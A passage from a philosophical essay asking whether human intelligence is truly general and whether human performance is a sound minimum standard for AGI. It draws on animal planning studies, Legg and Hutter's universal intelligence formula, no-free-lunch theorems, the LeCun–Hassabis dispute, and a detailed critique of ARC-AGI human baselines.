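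Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) ran a similar test with five ravens in *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering*. The birds learned to open a box with a stone and to trade a token with a person for food. Later, with the box or the trader out of sight, they could pick one object from a tray. They chose the useful object and used it about four times in five after a delay of 15 minutes, and did as well or better after 17 hours. They often chose it over a small piece of food on the same tray. Wild ravens don't barter or regularly use tools, so a specialised instinct for hiding food can't easily explain these results.

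The usual objection is that the birds didn't need to think about the future. Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf (2017) pointed out in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?* that the experimenters had already rewarded the ravens many times for using the right objects. The stone might have become attractive in itself, as a coin can to a child who has often exchanged one for sweets. Johan Lind (2018) made this objection precise in *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* by simulating an animal that learns which objects lead to food and comes to value the objects themselves, but never represents a future event. The simulated animal reproduced the main results of both the ape and the raven experiments. It also left the small piece of food, because it had come to value the tool more.

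That means choosing the right object is not enough to show that ravens plan, though it doesn't prove that real ravens work this way. The devaluation test for rats suggests a better test. The experimenter could let the raven see that the box was permanently broken, then offer the tray again. A raven that wanted the stone to use on the box should now take the food.

Even if the apes and ravens did plan, they formed an instrumental goal or two in captivity, with equipment that humans had built and taught them to use. Humans form a far wider range of instrumental goals, making different things to live in the Sahara than in the Arctic. Boyd and colleagues also find no convincing case of animals building up, over generations, complex skills that no individual could have learned alone. On present evidence, then, humans as a species very probably form instrumental goals more widely than anything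 else does. The gap between a single person and a single ape is harder to measure, because even a person alone in the desert has had years of teaching from other people.

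## Whether human intelligence is general

An Arctic hunter and a desert forager use very different materials, but for both of them, dropped objects fall, a stone stays where somebody put it, and the path that led to water yesterday probably leads there today. People could learn to live in every habitat on Earth without meeting a setting that lacked these regularities. Whether human intelligence is general therefore depends partly on whether and how much other settings count, including ones nobody has ever lived in.

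### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs. They turned their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. The formula treats it as a rule that gives the next action, whatever has happened so far.
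- μ (mu) is an environment. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Only environments where this total cannot exceed 1 are included.
- E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program runs on a fixed, idealised computer called the reference machine.
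- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Some environments must count more than others, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next one, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

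An agent that never forms instrumental goals will get a poor score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. From the top it always slides down, which earns sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that looks two turns ahead will climb in order to slide, but one that looks only one turn ahead has no reason to climb.

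Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it can do nothing outside chess. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. They are much less sure how people would score. A person should do well in extremely simple environments, but they call the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes signals from the human senses. They wonder whether some learning programs might score about as well as people, but say this is difficult to know without experiments. Even experiments could give only an estimate, since no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment.

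### How the weights change the ranking

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist collects the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the other two, while an all-rounder collects half the reward in each.

Specialist: (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.5

All-rounder: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/8 × 0.5) = 0.4375

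The specialist wins with these weights. If we reverse them, so that the specialist's environment has a weight of 1/8, the specialist scores only 0.125. The all-rounder then wins, because it does equally well in every environment and still scores 0.4375.

The weights can change even though both agents stay the same, because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A program that sets up a game of chess can be very short on a computer with the rules built in, but on one without them it has to spell out how every piece moves.

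This effect is limited because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to K. But even a 10-bit translator could change a weight by a factor of up to 1,024, and in the example a factor of four was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter admitted that the ranking of agents can depend on the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

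Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which one first action brings the full reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. They give this environment 0.999 of the total weight, leaving 0.001 for all the others. An agent then scores more than 0.999 if it happens to start with the right action and less than 0.001 if it doesn't, however clever or foolish it is afterwards.

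They prove that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum if we choose the right reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter designed, has the highest possible score on its own reference machine but can score close to zero on another.

This doesn't make every ranking equally reasonable. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs "unnatural", but they have no general way to identify a natural one. An earlier attempt tried to weight the machines by how easily each could imitate the others, but no stable set of weights exists. Another proposal requires a machine to be easy to translate into a standard one, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

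So we can't use the formula to tell whether humans are general until we choose how much weight to give each environment. People will do well if the weights favour environments like Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. For example, a self-driving car's software would drive better than AIXI, but it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

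### No free lunch

A well-known theorem seems to rule out general intelligence. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search methods, even a careful one and a random one, do equally well on average over all possible problems, provided that neither looks in the same place twice.

For example, a woman wants to find a coin by opening as few of three closed boxes as possible. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box she opens first, it contains a coin in four of them. In two more, she finds her first coin in the second box she opens, and in one she needs the third. The remaining arrangement has no coins. These numbers stay the same whatever order she chooses, even if she changes her plan after seeing an empty box, because she learns nothing about the other boxes from opening one when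 all eight arrangements count equally.

Now suppose that a man always fills the boxes from the right until he runs out of coins. The woman does best by starting on the right, but she would do badly that way if he filled them from the left. In Wolpert and Macready's terms, a method does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

The theorem therefore implies that nobody can do better than chance without assuming something about the world, and that every assumption does harm in some possible worlds. But different kinds of problems in our world may share the same regularities, so the theorem does not imply that each kind needs a separate method.

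Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that data from very different fields have patterns that a single learner can exploit. Data with a pattern can be compressed, so a short program can reproduce them. Among all strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so an average over all possible data is almost entirely an average over patternless noise. Real data usually compress well. To test whether one learner could work across fields, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks still learned from them, and the researchers proved that much of this success would carry over to new cases. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple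 number sequences, even before training.

Legg and Hutter reply to the theorem more briefly. It assumes that all problems count equally, and their formula gives problems unequal weights.

The theorem also doesn't show that humans in particular are specialised, because it applies equally to a person, a chess computer and a tossed coin. By that average, a person is no more general than a thermostat, so anyone who calls people more general than thermostats must mean something else.

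*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* combines the theorem with an argument about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically none. This would be a serious problem if learning one task never helped with another, but one skill can serve many tasks. For example, a child who has learned to read can use that skill for recipes, timetables and stories.

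### Taking on any goal

Another definition of generality is based on the goals an agent can accept. A system is *goal-complete* if it will act effectively toward any goal someone gives it. The idea comes from an analogy with computers. Early video games each ran on circuits built for that game alone, while later games were programs that ran on general-purpose chips. A goal-complete system would likewise be a general-purpose engine for pursuing goals, and each new goal would be like a new program.

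Supporters of this idea think that humans are already goal-complete, or close to it. If we ask a woman to get a shed painted before a wedding, find a lost cousin or reduce the number of frogs on a road, she can usually think of something useful to do. Nobody can even explain these goals to a dog. This is close to the sense of "general" that the argument from instrumental goals requires, since the woman gets the final goal from someone else and works out the means herself.

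But "any goal" includes goals that specify the exact position of every atom in the universe. Almost all goals of this kind are gibberish, and averaged over all of them, a person who tries hard does no better than one who acts at random, which again follows from the no-free-lunch theorem. Supporters answer that we call computers universal even though they fail an equally strict test. Most possible outputs are patternless strings too long for any computer on Earth to print. That seems fair, but computer scientists have an exact definition of universality that specifies which limits to ignore, and goal-completeness has no such definition yet.

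It is also unclear how well a system has to pursue its goals to count as goal-complete. A machine that tried random actions forever might eventually reach almost any specified state. To exclude it, supporters have to say that a goal-complete system makes progress reasonably quickly and reliably, which makes goal-completeness a matter of degree. One defence of the idea makes a much weaker claim about humans, that many of the cleverest quarter can make plans that work much better than chance for a very broad range of goals. This is easy to believe, but the other three-quarters of humanity also pursue instrumental goals, such as borrowing a bicycle pump.

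A more modest version would count only goals that one person can explain to another. Humans are very general by that test. But people can explain only the goals they can think of, so the test leaves out any goals that might show humans to be narrow.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, believes that humans think of themselves as general because they can't imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. In his view, quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), we are general across the things we can apprehend and don't notice the rest.

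In December 2025 LeCun, who was leaving Meta, put this more bluntly on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he dismissed the concept because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He called human generality "simply an illusion". One of his examples was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search the branching lines of play.

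Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on the social network X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. He called a system "general" if it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and said that human brains were approximately general in this sense. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

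Given "enough time and memory," a clerk could carry out any computer program by hand. A home computer from 1980 could also run any program under that condition, but nobody would call it generally intelligent, because somebody else has to write the programs. Hassabis is talking about learning, so he would have to show that a brain can find the right procedure as well as carry it out.

LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximately universal computers, but say it wouldn't matter if brains were, because people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. In their view, people define generality by what humans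 can do and then hold humans up as the perfect example of it.

The charge of circular reasoning is fair against anyone who defines generality in that way. The point about possible problems proves less, because any machine we could build would also handle only a tiny part of them. If that makes humans specialised, everything is specialised, and we need another word for the difference between Carlsen and a chess computer.

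LeCun gives a better example, which Yampolskiy also quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut the fibres from one eye and inserted a device that permanently shuffled them, so that the same signals arrived in the wrong places. LeCun is sure that the brain would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. A program that made no assumptions about which points in a picture were neighbours could learn from the shuffled picture as easily as from the original.

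If he is right, human sight depends on the brain's built-in assumption about wiring. But this is only a thought experiment about sight. A woman who couldn't see could still work out how to get a form to city hall, so the thought experiment is weak evidence against the claim that people form instrumental goals in many kinds of settings.

Some of François Chollet's examples, again in Yampolskiy's paper, are closer to planning. People are much better at finding the shortest route through a set of points than the longest. When they look for the longest, they do even worse than someone who always goes to the farthest point. The instructions for the two tasks differ by only one word. Goertzel's practical sign of a narrow system was that it stops working well when the task changes a little, and by that sign people are narrow here. Yet Legg and Hutter use a similar test to show how flexible people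 are. They say that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reprogrammed it. People evidently cope with some small changes much better than others, and we can't tell from two examples which kind is more common.

### Skills that no human can learn

Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything that another agent can learn. His own argument uses tasks that computer programs can already do, such as working out a password from the sound of typing, or predicting from a picture of the back of the eye whether a person smokes. He thinks that no human could learn to do these things without a computer. If so, humans are not general by his definition, and a machine with exactly human abilities would not be an AGI.

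He illustrates this with a company that announces a new AI. A customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that it is a human-level AI and that most people would fail too.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition is extremely strict. If one agent has a skill that no other agent can learn, none of the others is general. Yampolskiy mentions that humans can't learn to speak animal "languages", so by his definition, dolphins' ability to communicate with each other might be enough to show that human intelligence isn't general. He also accepts that an AGI in his sense would already be a superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the human level, though most people who use the term "AGI" mean something less capable.

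Whether human intelligence counts as general also depends largely on whether computers are ruled out. Suppose a doctor wants to know which of her patients smoke and has only pictures of their eyes. She can collect thousands of pictures of smokers and non-smokers and train a program to tell them apart. Training the program is an instrumental goal that lets her identify the smokers, even though she will never see the difference herself. If a warm coat counts as evidence of a hunter's intelligence, the program should count as evidence of hers. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a good one for the same reason. People are poor at searching through chess moves, so they built machines to do it.

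But tools can only make people so general. If the doctor hands her problem to an AI agent, and the agent decides to collect the pictures and works out how to train the program, then the agent rather than the doctor has formed those instrumental goals.

Yampolskiy also claims, less plausibly, that an agent that combined the abilities of the AI systems of 2020 would outperform any individual person on average across all possible problems. He thinks it would escape the no-free-lunch theorem because it could choose among many methods. But a rule for choosing among methods is itself a method, so the theorem applies to it too. If all problems count equally, the combined agent does no better on average than a person or random guessing. It could do better if some problems counted more than others, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, but then the result would depend on which weights we chose.

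### Which disagreements are about words

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recalls a similar dispute about probability. Scholars had been attacking one another's definitions when the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that some meant how strongly the evidence supports a claim, while others meant how often something happens in the long run. Carnap thought no broader concept covered both, so anyone who discussed probability had to say which one they meant.

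We can also describe what people can do without using the word "general". People can learn a very wide range of tasks, though they learn some much more easily than others, and computers are far better than people at chess. LeCun, Hassabis and Yampolskiy could all agree to this. LeCun even says in the paper he co-wrote that humans can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Whether to call such a creature general is a question about words, and so is most of Yampolskiy's disagreement with people who use "AGI" for a machine that matches humans.

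Step 2 of the argument, about forming instrumental goals in many kinds of setting, is also unaffected, because it doesn't contain the word "general". LeCun's or Yampolskiy's objections would apply to it only if "many" meant a large share of all the settings that a computer could simulate, but "many" here means less than that.

Other disagreements are about brains, and would remain even if people stopped using the word "general". Hassabis thinks a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable, while LeCun thinks it could never fully learn to use a shuffled optic nerve. Nobody can test all of Hassabis's claim, because nobody has unlimited time, but researchers could give people signals in unfamiliar arrangements and measure how much they learn.

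They also disagree about how far human learning extends beyond what evolution prepared people for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* says that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle. Hassabis replies that hunter-gatherer brains produced the Boeing 747. Testing the paper's claim would require specifying that range in advance. If aircraft design falls within it because our ancestors also made tools, almost anything people turn out to be good at will too, and the claim can't be proved wrong.

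Researchers also disagree about what AI research should try to build, which neither a dictionary nor an experiment can settle. LeCun and his co-authors want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system would have this if it could learn to do better than humans at anything important that humans do, and could also take on useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They reject the objection that this is only a quarrel about a word, because words matter a great deal when they define the aim of a field. Someone who believes that humans are general may think that copying humans is enough, and may never look for useful abilities that humans lack. But the definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence still compares machines with humans, and someone has to decide which tasks are important.

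## Human performance as the standard

LeCun and his co-authors want the field to stop aiming at AGI, but they still need to know how well humans perform tasks because they want machines to perform them better. Step 3 of the argument relies more heavily on human performance, because it makes that performance the minimum for general intelligence.

### Reasons for comparing machines with people

Humans are the one case of general intelligence that almost everyone accepts. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence" in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who proposes a definition can check it against humans. If a definition implies that no human is generally intelligent, as Yampolskiy's does, most people will doubt the definition before they accept that conclusion.

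Researchers can also test people, whereas they can't test AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, because no computer could run it. For that study, ARC Prize recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco and paid them about $130 each for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every environment they solved. It gave them the same information as it gave the AI systems.

Human performance is also a useful standard commercially, because companies want AI for work that people now do. A hospital considering an AI system to schedule its operations wants to know how the system compares with the person who schedules them now.

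These are good reasons to compare machines with people, but they don't show that human performance is the minimum for general intelligence. The hospital could reject a system that schedules badly without deciding whether the system is intelligent.

### Shifting, vague and unprincipled

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". They say it shifts because people revise the tests once machines pass them. Mastery of chess once seemed a high point of human intellect, but it stopped counting for much when machines achieved it. They quote a remark attributed to John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

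The ARC-AGI benchmarks have a similar history. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on the first, or 88 per cent with much more computing. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first time a system passed the nominal human baseline. ARC Prize released a harder benchmark in March 2025 and later a third. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did very well on the third in September 2026, but ARC Prize said this was not proof of AGI because closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

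A defender of the human standard can answer that the tests changed while human performance stayed the same. People had assumed that good chess required broad intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so they were right to drop chess as a test. Chollet and colleagues had begun work on their second benchmark in 2021, years before any system threatened the first. But a defender could give this answer after every AI success, so they should say in advance what would change their mind. ARC Prize (2025) has done this by saying it will accept that AGI exists when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This condition stays the same, but nobody could be certain that it had been met, because someone might later find another such task.

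The complaint about vagueness is the same problem of weights, applied to types of mental task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that for any method of calculating a total score, there is another about as plausible that gives a very different score.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) shows that two summaries of the same results can disagree even after we fix the tasks and their weights. Suppose that, across ten equally common types of task, one system scores 60 on every type, while another scores 100 on six and 0 on four. Both average 60. Majumdar also defines a stricter measure, the highest score that a system reaches on at least a chosen share of the tasks. If we require 90 per cent of the tasks, the first system still scores 60, but the second scores 0. If the average person scores 60 on every type, the second system matches human performance on average but falls far below it on the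 stricter measure.

Majumdar therefore rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition and calls it a sociological comparison. The phrase doesn't specify which people, which tasks, or how much time and equipment they may use. But his own framework suggests how to repair it. Anyone who specifies these things has made a true or false claim about performance on those tasks under those conditions.

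Vagueness also does no harm in clear cases. A system that does at least as well as people on every type of task matches or beats them overall however the tasks are weighted, and a thermostat falls far behind under any sensible weighting. But present AI systems fall between these cases, because they are far better than people at some things and worse at others. Step 1 reduces the problem by asking about only one ability, but someone still has to decide whether success at software tasks makes up for failure at kitchen tasks.

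Chilson and Schwitzgebel's last complaint is that the standard favours one species. Humans learn language easily, but they find abstract logic hard, read slowly, have a very limited working memory, and soon forget what they have learned. An unbiased judge might not choose this mixture as the model for all intelligence. They also ask why the standard isn't apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling".

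A defender of step 3 can reply that humans are the better example because apes, as far as anyone knows, form instrumental goals in fewer kinds of setting. This is true, but the best example of something doesn't set the minimum for it. The tallest man in a village is an excellent example of a tall person, but his neighbours can be tall without reaching his height. If an ape has some general intelligence, a machine that performs worse than humans might have some too.

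This seems to me the most damaging of the complaints, because it undermines the "only if" that the argument needs.

The defender can still stipulate that "general intelligence" means human-level general intelligence, but then step 5 means only that a system lacks that level. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, distinguishes the two meanings. Her "strict AGI" is indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. In a looser sense, many beings are general intelligences, because they combine different kinds of information and respond flexibly to new situations. Schneider notes that chatbots would have to become worse at some things to count as strict AGI. This is a good reason to ask whether a machine does at least as well as people rather than whether it performs like them.

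### One scale or many

Calling a machine's intelligence higher or lower than a human's assumes that the two belong on the same scale. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI researchers disagree about this, often without noticing. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity, and that scientists could in principle rank people, dolphins and programs by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of creature and its surroundings, and that ranking them against one another is meaningless. Many researchers hold views in between.

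Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which directions they have gone. This would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal would do better to remember landmarks. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate. Realists answer that ants and people use different methods to solve the same problem, which is finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that the problem is the same only to an observer who sees the ant in human terms.

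That reply goes too far. An ant and a hiker can both fail to get home, and an observer can compare how often each fails on the same terrain, whatever either has in mind, though the comparison would apply only to that terrain. Pluralism also has a problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues point out. If every strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligent, so does every species that has survived, and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

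Neither view gives humans a special place. For a realist, the human level is one point on a long scale, and a convenient one because everyone knows roughly where it is. A pluralist can compare a machine with people at a specific task, but will not conclude that the machine is less intelligent overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are closer to the pluralists. They define intelligence in every creature as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but deny that a single number can express it. Step 1 is compatible with their view, because researchers can compare how widely people and machines form instrumental goals without giving either an overall intelligence score.

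### Which human

People who accept the human standard still have to decide which human to measure AI against. In the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) point out that two of the possible choices exclude every actual person.

One of the two human standards is the top expert in each field. A system would have to operate as well as the best surgeon, write Tamil verse as well as the best Tamil poet, and match the best person in every other occupation. The other standard is a composite person who is merely competent at everything any human can do. Nobody is competent in every language and trade, so no human is generally intelligent by either standard, although humans were supposed to be the clear case. These standards may be useful for predicting when machines could replace a whole workforce, but they can't define general intelligence.

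Most adults would fail a standard that required them to match the median adult on each of several tests, although this standard sounds more reasonable. About half of all adults are below the median on any one test. With ten tests whose results were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share would be larger, but still well under half. A total score avoids this problem by letting strengths make up for weaknesses, but then we need weights again.

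The easiest standard for a system to meet is doing everything as well as one person whom we would call generally intelligent. It has to be the same person throughout, or the system could match one person's arithmetic, another's cooking and a third's sense of direction, and pass with a set of weaknesses that nobody has. This standard works well as a sufficient condition, but it is harder to use as a minimum because we would have to find the least capable person who still counts. The architect who kept an IQ of 125 after his brain operation but could no longer work effectively shows how hard that would be.

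The ordinary adult is the natural standard for forming instrumental goals, because almost any adult can think of borrowing a bicycle pump. The phrase "many kinds of setting" complicates this standard, because each person has usually learned only one or two of the many human ways of life. If a machine has to cope with all of them, we are again comparing it with a composite of people. But a language model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so comparing it with one person who has read none of that writing may make the machine look more capable than it is.

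Published definitions of AGI use different human standards. A Google DeepMind research statement, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, describes AGI as "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", without specifying which humans. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at the same company proposed a scale on which a "competent" system equals the median skilled adult. This standard is a modest composite of different people, since most adults skilled at translation are not skilled at tax law. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

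Chen and colleagues prefer several tiers of evidence to a single test. According to Johnson, who summarises their comment for the University of California, the first tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two. Few people could reach the second, so the standard is demanding in one way. But a person with a gold medal in mathematics can almost certainly find her way to city hall, and we can't assume the same of a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make this point about IQ tests, on which language models can score above the human average. High scores may go with wider abilities in people, but the same may not be true of machines.

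Oldenburg and colleagues describe François Chollet's 2019 proposal as a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how well it performs a particular task. By this measure, a machine could match a person's score on a task and still fall short because it needed far more practice or computing to do so.

### A score above the average and below the group

ARC-AGI-2 shows how much it can matter which human is used as the standard. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each into a hole of the same shape.

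Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room. ARC Prize reports two human results for the 120 puzzles in its unpublished "semi-private" set. The average person solved 60 per cent, but each puzzle was solved by at least two people, so the panel as a whole scores 100 per cent. In February 2026, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reported a system that scored 72.9 per cent, then the highest score on the verified leaderboard. This was above the average person's score and below the panel's.

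People and machines worked on the same set of puzzles and had two attempts at each. Chollet and colleagues divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public, semi-private and private test sets. The puzzles are therefore comparable, but the human average is less certain than it looks.

Chollet and colleagues give three other averages. People succeeded in 62 per cent of all attempts, including attempts at puzzles left out of the final benchmark. On the puzzles in the final benchmark, they succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts, and the average success rate per puzzle was 75 per cent. The last two figures can differ because different numbers of people tried each puzzle. For example, if two people try an easy puzzle and both solve it, while eight try a hard one and two solve it, 40 per cent of attempts succeed, but the average of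 the two puzzles' success rates (100 and 25 per cent) is 62.5 per cent. Land's system scores higher than the 62 and 66 per cent averages but not the 75 per cent one.

In *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a user of the web forum LessWrong argues that the 75 per cent mostly reflects easier puzzles meant for training. The user reads from a chart that about 4.8 people solved the average semi-private puzzle. The human average was therefore 53 per cent or lower if nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and 60 per cent if eight did. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model in Land's comparison, scored 54.2 per cent, which is above the first estimate and below the second. Land's system scored above both.

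The panel was bound to score 100 per cent, because Chollet and colleagues kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, at least in part. A panel can reach this score without brilliant individuals. If each of ten people has an even chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Even if only one person in nine could solve a puzzle, about a quarter of such puzzles would be kept if nine people tried them. The panel also never had to agree on an answer, whereas a real team in which two people were right and seven were wrong might well have chosen a wrong one.

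Land's system is something like a team. It produces candidate answers separately using text, images and computer code, and then a model compares all the reasoning and chooses which answers to submit. The human panel doesn't have to make that choice. The system therefore has an advantage when compared with one person, but a disadvantage when compared with the panel.

The ranking changes again if efficiency counts. ARC Prize compares costs, because money is easy to measure for both people and machines.

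| Solver | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Average tested person | 60% | $17 |
| Human panel | 100% | $17 |
| o3-preview, March 2025 (partial results) | 4% | $200 |
| GPT-5.2 (X-High) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Land's system, February 2026 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's system did better than the average person but cost more than twice as much, while GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse than the average person at about a ninth of the human cost. Most of the human cost was the fee paid to participants for turning up, and ARC Prize thinks the true human cost is probably between $2 and $5. None of these amounts includes the cost of training the model or raising the person.

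Scores have risen since, and the LessWrong user records 85 per cent for Google's Gemini Deep Think, well above every estimate of the human average. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How baselines go wrong

For years the human score on the first ARC-AGI benchmark was 97 or 98 per cent, a figure that came from two people. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested 1,729 people on the public puzzles over the Internet. On the harder half, the average score was 64.2 per cent with three attempts, 60.2 with two, and 47.8 with one. The original pair had solved hidden puzzles that were, if anything, harder still, so the two were far from typical.

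The measured human score also depends on the choice of puzzles. An earlier study used 40 of the 400 easier puzzles and put human accuracy at 83.8 per cent. LeGris and colleagues measured 76.2 per cent across all 400.

Of the 946 people who worked on the harder puzzles, 242 gave up before finishing their five. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average score would have been 55.9 per cent if these people had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9 per cent if they had solved them all. The researchers consider both extremes unrealistic, but the true average could lie anywhere between them. Individual scores varied much more than this, with a third of participants solving every puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none.

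Sometimes people get better conditions than machines. ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 listed a human average of 64.2 per cent on the older benchmark next to AI scores from two attempts. People had been allowed three attempts for that average, and with two they averaged 60.2 per cent.

The test conditions for ARC-AGI-2 probably lowered human scores. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they could earn more by skipping the hard ones. Someone who spent ten minutes on a puzzle with an even chance of solving it could expect to earn $2.50. In the same time, they could try four puzzles at the median time of 2.3 minutes each and, at the average success rate of 62 per cent, expect to earn about $12. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a sensible decision to move on could be recorded as a failure.

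Unequal instructions can reverse the result of a comparison between people and models. *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a test of sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the windows dropped are heavy", where "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this kind. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few examples to the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

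Comparing people and machines requires choosing which human result to use, and that choice can change. ARC Prize originally measured efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 against the second-best player on each level, but this meant a single lucky run could set the standard. It now uses the median player, which changes the meaning of "human level". This and a related change raised AI systems' scores by only about half a percentage point.

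### Performance and competence

A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the subject, and a nervous one can fail despite knowing it. Psychologists call the exam result performance and the student's underlying ability competence. Millière and Rathkopf define competence, for machines as well as people, as the capacity to meet a test's standard of success under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily ask whether a language model succeeded for the wrong reasons, but seldom whether it failed for the wrong reasons.

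Animal research has the same problem. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red mark on an animal's body and checks whether the animal tries to remove it after seeing its reflection. An animal that doesn't care about red marks will fail, even if it recognises itself.

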